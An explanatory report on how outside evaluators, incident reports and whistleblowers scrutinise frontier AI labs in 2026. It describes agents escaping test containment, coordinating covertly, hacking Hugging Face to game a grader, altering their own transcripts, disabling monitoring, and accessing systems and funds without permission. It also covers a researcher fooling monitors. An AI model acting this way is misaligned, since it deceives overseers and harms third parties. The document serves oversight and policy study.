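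In January 2026 Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). Its founding paper, *Frontier AI Auditing*, uses a different scale, four AI Assurance Levels, to rate how far readers can rely on an audit. The levels run from an audit of particular systems over a limited period to continuous checks that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. An auditor near the lowest level might test Anthropic's claim on one model and accept the company's records as genuine. An auditor at the highest level would repeat the tests as the models changed and look for signs that someone had altered the records or supplied a weaker model. A high level of assurance requires deep access, but that access isn't enough if the company chooses which files the auditor opens.

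### METR's inspection of four companies

METR published the broadest inspection so far, its Frontier Risk Report, in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the four companies let METR use their most capable internal models and gave it unpublished information, including how they used the models internally.

METR wanted to know whether AI agents at these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission. It first tested the agents' abilities on six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, including one to hack METR's own infrastructure. Agents could finish software projects that would take experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategy, stealth and predicting what an opponent would do.

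METR then looked for signs that agents would misbehave. On hard tasks, the agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their permissions to complete the task or appear to have completed it. METR knew of no agent that had taken extreme steps to gain lasting power, except in artificial scenarios.

To test Anthropic's safeguards, a METR researcher worked inside the company for several weeks and played the part of a misbehaving model. The researcher disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. But the researcher had planned the attacks in private notes, and monitors that also covered those notes would have caught the attacks almost immediately. Today's models do their hardest reasoning in text that a company can read, so METR concluded that it would be very hard for a model to defeat the monitors. An evaluator who could only send prompts to the model could not have learned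 this, because the result depends on software outside the model.

METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running if the company had seriously tried to shut it down. It expected sturdier rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

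The companies had considerable control over the evidence and what METR could publish. Cotra (2026), who helped run the process, describes it in *Total research transparency would be nice*. METR had to show in advance how each question was relevant to misalignment risk, so it could not make open-ended requests such as "describe your training process in detail". Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and the companies could redact what they had shared at their discretion. For months, only a small group within METR could discuss all the material. When the group could consult more of their peers, those peers raised considerations the group had missed.

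This makes the report more useful for answering METR's questions than for finding dangers that nobody at METR had thought of. Some of the answers also depend on the companies' honesty. For example, all four companies said they did not use designs that let a model reason in a form people can't read. If one of them did, the finding about monitors would be much weaker. METR also tested how well the models performed when they could not write out their reasoning, so it did not rely only on the companies' word.

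### What reviewers found in Anthropic's risk reports

METR has also reviewed several of the risk reports Anthropic writes about its own models, and METR's access has varied. For the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR internal documents, written answers and interviews with staff.

In May 2026, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated AI research. One reason was that the company's staff survey was weak evidence of the level of risk. METR's earlier research had shown that people struggle to answer such surveys accurately.

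The August report argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and on its efforts to train models to behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their agreement therefore gives less reassurance as models become more capable.

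Anthropic withheld some examples from the public version, so its readers could not have reached the same view of the safeguards as the reviewers. Those examples led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The public now knows that the published evidence made the monitoring look too strong, but not what happened in the examples or how serious they were.

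Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have redacted any part of it or vetoed its publication, but did neither. After hearing Anthropic's comments, the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

METR had much more access for two assessments published on November 5. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR was free to give its main conclusions about risk in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid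 helping other AI developers.

METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know roughly what is missing. But it also says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another expert might have interpreted that evidence differently, and nobody outside the two organizations can examine it.

Preparing for an inspection can also uncover problems by accident. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and reported three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during tests. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, its staff noticed a set that the search had missed, which led them to a fourth incident, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Anthropic might not have found it if it hadn't had to collect transcripts for METR.

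### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Amodei proposed that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to its employees'. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trained its models. He compared them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, and he committed Anthropic to the plan whether or not its rivals followed. Altman made the same promise for OpenAI on September 12. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also supported the idea.

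On September 18 the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluation groups that includes METR and AVERI, replied with an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Its signers include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The letter now has more than 200 signatures, according to the *Governance* page of Transluce, the evaluation group that founded and chairs the Forum.

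The signers want evaluators to be independent, meaning no lab should own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or pay them according to what they find. Evaluators also need funding that continues whatever they conclude and protection from retaliatory lawsuits, so that a company cannot punish them for unflattering results. They should also be able to speak directly to the company's board.

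Anthropic acted first. Akinai (2026), a Japanese news article, reported that on October 15 the company announced it had begun giving six METR staff members nearly the same access to its internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team, along with company computers and office space. Anthropic cannot veto METR's publication of its risk analysis.

On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a project in which six people will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine OpenAI's control over them. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week study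 of OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training.

The table compares the two companies' terms with three other conditions in the letter.

| | What the signers want | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | The same systems, data, tools and spaces as senior staff doing similar work, and private talks with employees | Close to that of its own risk team | Selected models, data, records and staff, within an agreed scope |
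| Publication | Evaluators control their reports, and the company can redact only to protect a few listed interests | No veto over the risk analysis, but the company can redact non-public information | The company can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavorable |
| Openness about limits | Evaluators disclose their methods, access and terms | METR can say whether redactions affected its findings | Apollo can explain how redactions affected its conclusions |

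OpenAI's pilot is clearly narrower than what Altman promised. He pledged "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the work and the choice of evaluators but says the pilot does not meet the pledge. He also thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. That would fit poorly with the letter's condition on independence.

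OpenAI restricts when evaluators can publish what its employees tell them. If an engineer told Apollo that a monitor had been switched off for a week, for example, Apollo couldn't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently. The rule makes sense because an employee may be mistaken or know only part of the story, but it also gives OpenAI some control over the evidence that is hardest to get from documents. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how this limits Apollo's conclusions, which makes the rule less useful for hiding bad news.

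### Can the evaluators be independent?

Outside evaluators depend on AI companies for access, and this dependence is the hardest to remove. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff to check the company and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. On this view, Amodei's comparison with banking fails, because a bank can't dismiss its supervisors. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) makes the argument through a story about an evaluator who fears that a harsh report will mean no more invitations. Bak-Coleman points out that the Forum's own standard for independent evaluations, AEF-1, cannot deal with that fear.

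METR's record is some evidence against the charge. In May it said publicly that an Anthropic report did not support its own conclusion, and by October METR had more access than before. That doesn't settle the matter, because outsiders can't see criticisms that an evaluator softened or left out, and they don't hear from evaluators that no company invited. Even if everyone at METR were completely frank, Anthropic could still end the arrangement unless a law or a binding contract prevented it.

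Money is a smaller problem for these groups than critics sometimes suggest. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, although companies give it free access to models. AVERI refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives but accepts free use of models from six companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) examines the billionaires and charitable foundations that fund many of the Forum's members and also have ties to the AI industry. A donor with a stake in a lab could influence an evaluator even if the lab pays it nothing.

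Donations may also be too small to pay for regular audits of every lab. According to MINT Research, Brundage has suggested a common fund that companies could pay into, or an arrangement in which they "can pay but not select" their auditors. Who chooses the auditor matters as much as who pays, because auditors who compete for a lab's business have a reason to be lenient. Even the Illinois law leaves each developer to hire its own auditor.

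Evaluators and lab staff also tend to know each other. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research center that hosts some lab staff. Gyges argues that accountants with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. People also move between lab work and evaluation. The chief executive of Guidelight, a member of the Forum, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. According to Bak-Coleman, the Forum's employment rule does not cover recent employment, past consulting or pending job offers.

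A complete ban on such ties would probably exclude many of the people who know how to test a frontier model. Disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods, both included in OpenAI's terms, are more practical. But an evaluator who is negotiating for a job at the company should have to leave the inspection, even when expertise is scarce.

Even if an evaluator is fully independent, the public still has to trust it. When Anthropic redacts the most informative evidence, readers who distrusted the company have to decide whether they trust METR. They also have to believe that METR's methods work. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports doubts about both the state of the science and the evaluators' independence.

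Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that companies state specific safety claims and that evaluators publicly report which ones they could verify or disprove. Readers could then learn that a claim had failed without seeing all the evidence. The Forum's signers want each lab to admit several organizations and let them publish their disagreements. They also say that evaluators inside the companies should add to public disclosure, not replace it.

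Cotra would prefer a system in which anyone could see almost all AI research. Outsiders, including scientists at rival companies, could then check the evidence themselves instead of relying on METR. She concedes that this would eliminate valuable trade secrets and give up much of America's lead over China, and she expects something closer to third-party auditing.

### Letting evaluators in safely

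Everyone with deep access to a model is a security risk. An evaluator with grey-box access might be able to work out a model's size and design from its word probabilities, and a malicious evaluator could use a version of the model without safeguards to plan a cyberattack. Evaluators who visit several labs may also carry ideas between them without meaning to. Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage these risks with methods already used in other industries, such as temporary accounts, supervised reading rooms and records of which files each visitor opened. These methods take staff time, and some labs may not have people with the right experience.

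Evaluators also have secrets to protect. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that most work on access overlooks this. If an evaluator runs its tests through a company's servers, the company can see the questions and could train its next model on them.

In summer 2026 AVERI and Google tried to avoid both problems by using a "secure enclave", a sealed part of a computer whose contents neither side can read. AVERI supplied encrypted test questions and Google an encrypted model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The enclave ran only code that both had approved, and only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers. According to MINT Research, the encryption should add less than 5% to the computing needed, and most of the cost came from legal agreements and checking code.

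The method still required some trust in Google, because AVERI could not inspect all of the company's code and relied on Google's own services to confirm that the enclave was genuine. The model was also small enough to run on a single chip, whereas the largest models need many. An enclave can keep a test private, but it can't replace interviewing engineers or searching internal documents.

AVERI gave its results to Google in confidence, and neither of them published a safety score for Gemini.

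## Incident reports, leaks and employees who speak out

Outside evaluators see what a company agrees to show them, but accidents, victims and worried employees can reveal information the company had not planned to disclose. In the second half of 2026, these sources produced some of the most detailed public evidence about models that only lab staff use.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they found a way to leave each other messages, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, using login details they had found online and previously unknown flaws. An internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release did most of this. GPT-5.6 Sol, which has since been released, played a smaller part.

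The dates up to July 21 come mainly from OpenAI's August technical report and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training exchange messages and reach the internet without permission | One team at OpenAI |
| June 27 | An alert leads security staff to the agents' message board | OpenAI's responders, who let the test continue |
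| July 5–7 | Agents' activity has crashed an internal service, which OpenAI rebuilds before it resumes testing | OpenAI's security team and, in part, the maker of the flawed software |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face | Nobody at OpenAI |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the attack and says it has informed law enforcement | The public, but not whose agents did it |
| July 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack affected its data | OpenAI still doesn't know its own agents were responsible |
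| July 19–20 | A new alert leads OpenAI to connect its tests with the attack | OpenAI, then Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces its role | The public |
| August 26 | OpenAI and METR publish detailed reports | The public learns that OpenAI staff had seen warning signs since May |
| September 30 | California serves a subpoena on OpenAI | State investigators, who hear of more than 80 incidents |
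| November 16 | California sues OpenAI | The public learns that number |

OpenAI staff noticed the message board twice before the attack. But the leaders who handled the July 5 outage did not know about the board or understand why it mattered, so they fixed the broken service and let testing resume. OpenAI concedes that some of the early signs could have led it to respond sooner.

The company's timeline covers technical events and doesn't show when the company first told a regulator. SB 53 didn't require it to report the break-in to California.

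### How the account changed

When OpenAI (2026) first announced its role in the attack on Hugging Face, it said the agents had been trying to get the answers to the test. It described one of the models as "pre-release", then explained a week later that this was an internal prototype it had never intended to release. It also said, truthfully, that its security team had discovered the activity internally, but this was three days after Hugging Face had announced the attack. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI didn't know about the breach until a week after it happened.

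For the first month, Hugging Face, the victim, was a better source of information about the incident than OpenAI. On July 29 Hugging Face published a 23-page report, while OpenAI added seven bullet points to its announcement, according to Fortune (2026).

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from the safety group Redwood Research, then corrected the earlier account of the agents' motive. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Within hours of starting the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the test answers, but they wrongly believed the scoring program would also check how they had got them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked so they could trick it.

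Some agents also tried to alter the records of their own actions. METR found successful alterations, all of them small, in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Even small alterations are a concern because transcripts are investigators' main evidence of what agents did and why.

OpenAI set the dates that METR's investigation would cover. These excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems and the company's handling of it all. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, though METR says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except in cases it points out. The transcripts were so long that METR had to use AI agents to read much of them, and it says these agents are often unreliable.

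Fortune (2026) reports that critics also asked why the investigators got only six days at OpenAI's offices. This complaint is weaker, because OpenAI had planned on two days and invited the team back twice to fill gaps in the evidence. The restricted scope was a bigger problem, because no independent party examined whether OpenAI should have stopped the tests in May or June.

METR also admits in a footnote that it knew a report like this might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some judgment calls in the drafting. It stands by its conclusions, but what METR acknowledges is close to the fear that Bak-Coleman described.

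According to The Decoder, METR now wants independent investigations of such incidents to trace the behavior to particular training runs and judge whether the company's fixes would work. That could take weeks or months, so METR suggests narrower inquiries could give the public the basic facts sooner.

### Incidents that the reports left out

In late August two researchers searched the internet for signs of unauthorized activity by AI agents. They found more than 15,000 edits on DseWiki, a little-used German site for programmers, where agents had been trading messages. OpenAI told Reuters that this activity was unrelated to the Hugging Face incident and would not have belonged in a report on it.

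A human moderator began deleting the agents' pages on June 2. Most of the edits date from the week after June 16, according to a timeline by the software developer Simon Willison. Activity stopped almost completely on June 22, presumably because OpenAI intervened. If so, the company knew about the wiki more than two months before the public did. In *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, Nolan (2026) criticizes OpenAI for staying quiet.

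On July 28 OpenAI said it knew of no other activity of similar severity or scale. That may have been accurate, since the Hugging Face attack had compromised a whole platform, but the public could not have learned from it that agents had also taken over a wiki. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes how volunteers soon found more affected sites.

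OpenAI then began to publish incident reports regularly. On September 16 it released six reports and introduced a process for staff to report problems internally, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). A month later its disclosure page listed 19 incidents, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). In one, an internal model got past the access controls of an unnamed government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. In another, a model made a payment from a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet. Both models' written reasoning included questions about whether their actions were ethical or permitted, but they went ahead.

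### A senator's questions and California's lawsuit

On September 9 Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) sent Altman seven questions, with answers due by September 24. He asked for a list of every incident in which agents had escaped containment and every website they had used to coordinate. He asked whether OpenAI had restricted METR's evidence, when it had learned about the other websites, and why it hadn't disclosed them. Two questions were about GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released on September 3 while acknowledging that it was harder to monitor. Last, he asked when OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee had learned of the breaches and whether the company had rejected any of the committee's advice.

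Unlike a letter from a single senator, a subpoena legally requires a company to respond. California's investigators got at least a partial answer to Blumenthal's first question. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, and that it had made only 27 public.

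Attorney General Rob Bonta sued on November 16, reportedly under two general laws. California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and Bonta argues that OpenAI's promises about safety were deceptive. Public nuisance law covers interference with rights that a whole community shares. Governments have traditionally used it against hazards such as pollution, and California has won a nuisance case against makers of lead paint. Bonta could use these laws for the break-in because neither requires as much harm as SB 53 does.

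The Unfair Competition Law allows a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, and Bonta is suing both the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the total would be:

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

Courts can count violations more strictly. In a case about misleading medical marketing, California courts counted individual communications as violations and fined Johnson & Johnson about $302 million. Bonta also wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged violations, which could cost it far more than $400,000.

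OpenAI told the Associated Press that California's suit singles it out for a problem every major lab has identified, and that it has investigated the problem openly since July. Boone (2026), *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta used some of the company's own publications against it, including its October disclosure that internally deployed agents had been able to suppress alerts and turn off monitoring.

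Other labs may conclude from this that they should publish less. But Bonta also accuses OpenAI of hiding the extent of the problem, so a lab that published less would risk the same accusation. The effect on disclosure will depend largely on whether the court treats OpenAI's published reports as a point in its favor. The court has not yet ruled on any of the allegations.

### Why some disclosures took longer

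In July, the UK AI Security Institute was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and the cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project, then created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. In October, it published an analysis, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, and Anthropic published its own, which called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

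| Case | When it happened | When the public learned | Who revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 16, and OpenAI's role on July 21 | The victim, then OpenAI |
| German wiki | Mainly June 16–22 | Early September | Independent researchers, through Reuters |
| Cryptocurrency wallet | June 26 | Mid-October | OpenAI, which discovered it in September |
| UK test | July | October | The institute and Anthropic |

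A disclosure can be late because nobody has noticed the incident or because the people who know about it don't publish. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI took a week to notice the incident, but only a day to go public once it had made the connection. By then it had little choice, because Hugging Face had already announced the attack, had found the address of an OpenAI system in its own investigation, and might soon have named OpenAI.

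Nobody forced OpenAI to disclose the German wiki incident. The site was nearly abandoned, and its moderator seems to have treated the edits as ordinary spam. OpenAI itself didn't notice the wallet incident for at least two months. An incident from October 6 was on its disclosure page by October 16, which suggests that better monitoring and the new process have helped OpenAI notice and disclose incidents sooner, though one case is weak evidence.

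The British institute had run the test itself, so it didn't have to work out whose model was responsible. It probably needed some of the three months for analysis, and the public learned more from that analysis than it would have from a quick announcement. The institute replayed the scenario and found that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often, even though the model often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to tell how much their behavior would improve outside a test.

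### What insiders have revealed

An OpenAI employee told Time magazine that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while", a remark Blumenthal quoted to Altman. OpenAI confirmed this over the following weeks by publishing incidents.

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of AI labs gave their opinion on the pace of development by signing an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The number matters because signers risk annoying their employers and have money and careers at stake in the industry. But the public can't learn facts about any model from the signatures, or infer from them what the employees who didn't sign believe.

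On November 24 Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their strongest internal models can be safely released. Both companies had found these models hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

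The report draws on more than two dozen of the thousands of people who work at the two companies, so it can't show how common these doubts are. Outsiders also can't test the models to check whether the doubters are right. Still, neither company dismissed the concern in its response, and OpenAI's disclosure about agents turning off monitoring makes it more believable.

### From exit agreements to whistleblower laws

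Insiders used to have more reason to keep quiet. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported for Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements that barred them from ever criticizing the company or mentioning that the agreements existed. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned, which could be worth more than everything else they owned. Altman said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the threat to the shares. OpenAI dropped the terms and released former employees from them.

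The next month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", six of them anonymously. The signers asked companies not to enforce agreements that prohibit criticism, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent organization, and to support open criticism. They also asked companies not to punish employees who went public after other channels had failed.

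Several laws now provide part of this:

| Law | Who it protects | What they can report | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | Specific and substantial dangers from catastrophic risks, and breaches of SB 53 | Other staff, contractors and anyone who goes to the press |
| New York's general whistleblower law | Employees, former employees and many contractors | Lawbreaking, and specific and substantial dangers to the public | Anyone who goes to the press |
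| US federal law | Depends on the subject | Certain kinds of wrongdoing, such as misleading investors | AI dangers that break no existing rule |
| EU whistleblower directive | Workers, contractors and former staff | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act since August 2026 | Dangers that break no EU rule, and probably many staff based in the US |

SB 53 also requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to employees who use it. If a member of the OpenAI team that saw the message board in late May had warned the state, SB 53 would have protected them only if managing such risks was part of their job. They would also have needed reasonable grounds to connect notes between agents with a disaster on the scale the law covers. California protects any employee who reports a crime or other violation, but agents passing notes inside a company's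 own systems may not break any law.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would fill part of the federal gap, but Congress does not appear to have passed it.

The EU directive comes closest to meeting the letter's last request, because it can protect someone who goes public if the authorities have not acted in time or if the public is in imminent danger. American employees who talk to reporters about a danger usually have no such protection, which helps explain why Axios's sources did not give their names.

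### What case reports can prove

One well-documented incident can disprove a general claim. After July, for example, nobody could still say that OpenAI's test environment reliably kept its models off the internet. Incidents can also prove that the public was uninformed. The wiki edits were on an open website all summer before anyone reported what they were.

Cases are much worse at showing how often something happens, because:

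incidents in the public record = incidents that happened × share noticed × share disclosed

California's figures are rare evidence of what share of known incidents a company discloses. If both counts use the same definition, OpenAI had disclosed at most about a third of the incidents it knew of (27 out of more than 80). Nobody knows what share of all its incidents OpenAI noticed. If it noticed half, there were about 160 incidents, and if it noticed a tenth, there were about 800.

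Databases of AI incidents add errors of their own. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has two entries for the German wiki in its incident monitor, both with summaries written by AI. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) dates the start of the incident to May 2023, and OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) dates it to spring 2024. Both years are wrong, and anyone counting entries by year would count the same incident twice.

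Counts of disclosed incidents are also a poor way to compare labs, since a company that searches harder and publishes more will look worse. OpenAI has disclosed more incidents than Anthropic, but that doesn't show that its models misbehave more. Anthropic at least said how many transcripts it first searched, so readers can compare the number of incidents with the size of the search. The British institute went further and replayed its scenario many times, which gives a true rate, though only for that scenario.

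Investigators could estimate the number of unnoticed incidents by comparing two independent searches, as biologists do to estimate the size of an animal population. Suppose OpenAI's full list has 80 incidents and outside researchers find 12 on their own, 8 of which are on the list. If OpenAI caught the same two-thirds share of all incidents, the total would be 80 × 12 ÷ 8 = 120. The true number would probably be higher, because conspicuous incidents are easier for both sides to find, and outsiders can find only those that leave traces on the open web. The public can't do this calculation while most of OpenAI's list is secret, but California's investigators may be able to.

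## Models used inside companies before the public sees them

Incidents show what internal models have done, but not how much stronger they are than the models on sale. The best evidence of that difference comes from METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power and AI use. Anthropic redacted the assessment heavily but let METR publish a chart that puts internal and public models on one scale.

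### How far ahead the internal models are

The scale is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The research group Epoch AI built the original index to combine a model's results on many tests into one number. A simple average wouldn't work, because models take different tests and 40% on a hard one can be more impressive than 80% on an easy one. The index therefore gives each model a capability *C*, and each test a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*, which measures how sharply scores rise with capability. It then finds the values that best fit all the known results:

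expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−*a* × (*C* − *D*)))

A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50% on it. Epoch AI set the scale arbitrarily, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. When the index began, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of METR's "time horizon", the length of task that a model can complete about half the time. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person.

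In *If it's not safe for the public*, Jacob Brinton used METR's chart to calculate the daily gap between Anthropic's internal and public models from late February to late September 2026. Brinton counted an internal model from the date most employees could use it. The average gap was about 5 points, or 5.4 after allowing for the weeks in June when Anthropic had to withdraw Fable. The gap remained at the end of the period. A Chinese news article, 新智元's *Anthropic最强Model 4首次曝光！RSI狂飙2倍速* (2026), gives METR's scores as 178.6 for an internal model called Model 4 and 174.5 for the public Claude Opus 5.5.

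Points mean more when converted into time. The best public score on the Epoch index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. If the two scales match, then:

5 points ÷ 14 points a year = 0.36 years, or a little over four months

Anthropic's staff were therefore using models about four months ahead of the public ones, measured by the whole industry's recent progress. But *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* points out that the scales may not match, because Anthropic's version also uses internal tests. Anthropic's models had been gaining about 29 points a year on AECI, so the 5-point gap equals only about two months of progress at that pace. The two-month figure is the better guide to how long Anthropic would need to close the gap, because it measures the gap and the pace on the same scale.

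These two figures may not apply to other labs. Nobody appears to have published a similar comparison for OpenAI or Google, which may hold models back for longer or release them sooner. The seven months also include the period when Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from general sale because of its hacking ability, a delay that may not be typical even of Anthropic. The date when most employees got a model also doesn't show how long the team that trained it had already been using it.

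The tests are also becoming too easy to measure the strongest models well. Model 4 scored above 50% on all 15 tests it took. According to 新智元, METR found that three of the tests contained faulty or unusually hard questions, and leaving them out raised the model's score by 1.1 points. That is a noticeable change compared with a gap of about 4 points.

### Why the same delay matters more as progress speeds up

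A company could keep to the same release schedule and still leave the public further behind, because:

gap in points = points gained per year × delay in years

Before October 2025, Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year, so a two-month delay before release put the public models about 2.5 points behind the internal ones. At 29 points a year, the same delay means a gap of nearly 5 points, and if the pace doubled again, the gap would be nearly 10. Patel also expects the delay to grow.

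These figures make the speed-up look more certain than it is. METR's main estimate is that Anthropic's scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable analyses of the data give 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from every developer gives 1.4. METR says this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

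Anthropic suggested in August that new tools and tests might have caused a single jump in its scores. METR checked this by fitting two trends to the scores of models up to Mythos 5, one with a single jump and one with lasting acceleration, and using each to predict the scores of four later models. According to 新智元, lasting acceleration predicted better in 81% of statistical resamples, with an error of 1.9 points against 3.9 for the single jump. The test covered only four models, but the result is evidence against a single jump.

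METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current speed-up. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why this would mean that AI is making researchers far more than twice as productive. Models improve through more computing power for training and through better methods. If only the methods improve faster, they have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Researchers need both their own labor and computing power for experiments to find better methods, and if the two matter equally:

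speed-up in methods = √(speed-up in labor)

Speeding up methods two- to threefold therefore requires speeding up labor four- to ninefold. Cotra raises the labor estimate to about tenfold because researchers use up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold speed-up, which is close to Cotra's estimate, but such self-reports are unreliable.

Anthropic sounded more confident in public than in the private report it gave METR. Its public risk report in August said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. The difference matters because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy treats a doubling of progress as a threshold if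 AI is plausibly the cause. In early November Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has.

### Four proposals

In October, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed requiring labs to tell the federal government how they use AI to develop new models, DiMolfetta reported. SB 53's confidential summaries of internal-use risk don't have to cover how much AI is speeding up research. To be useful, the proposed reports would need figures like METR's, including each internal model's test scores and the date staff began using it. Officials could then calculate the gap between each lab's internal and public models, and the labs wouldn't have to slow down.

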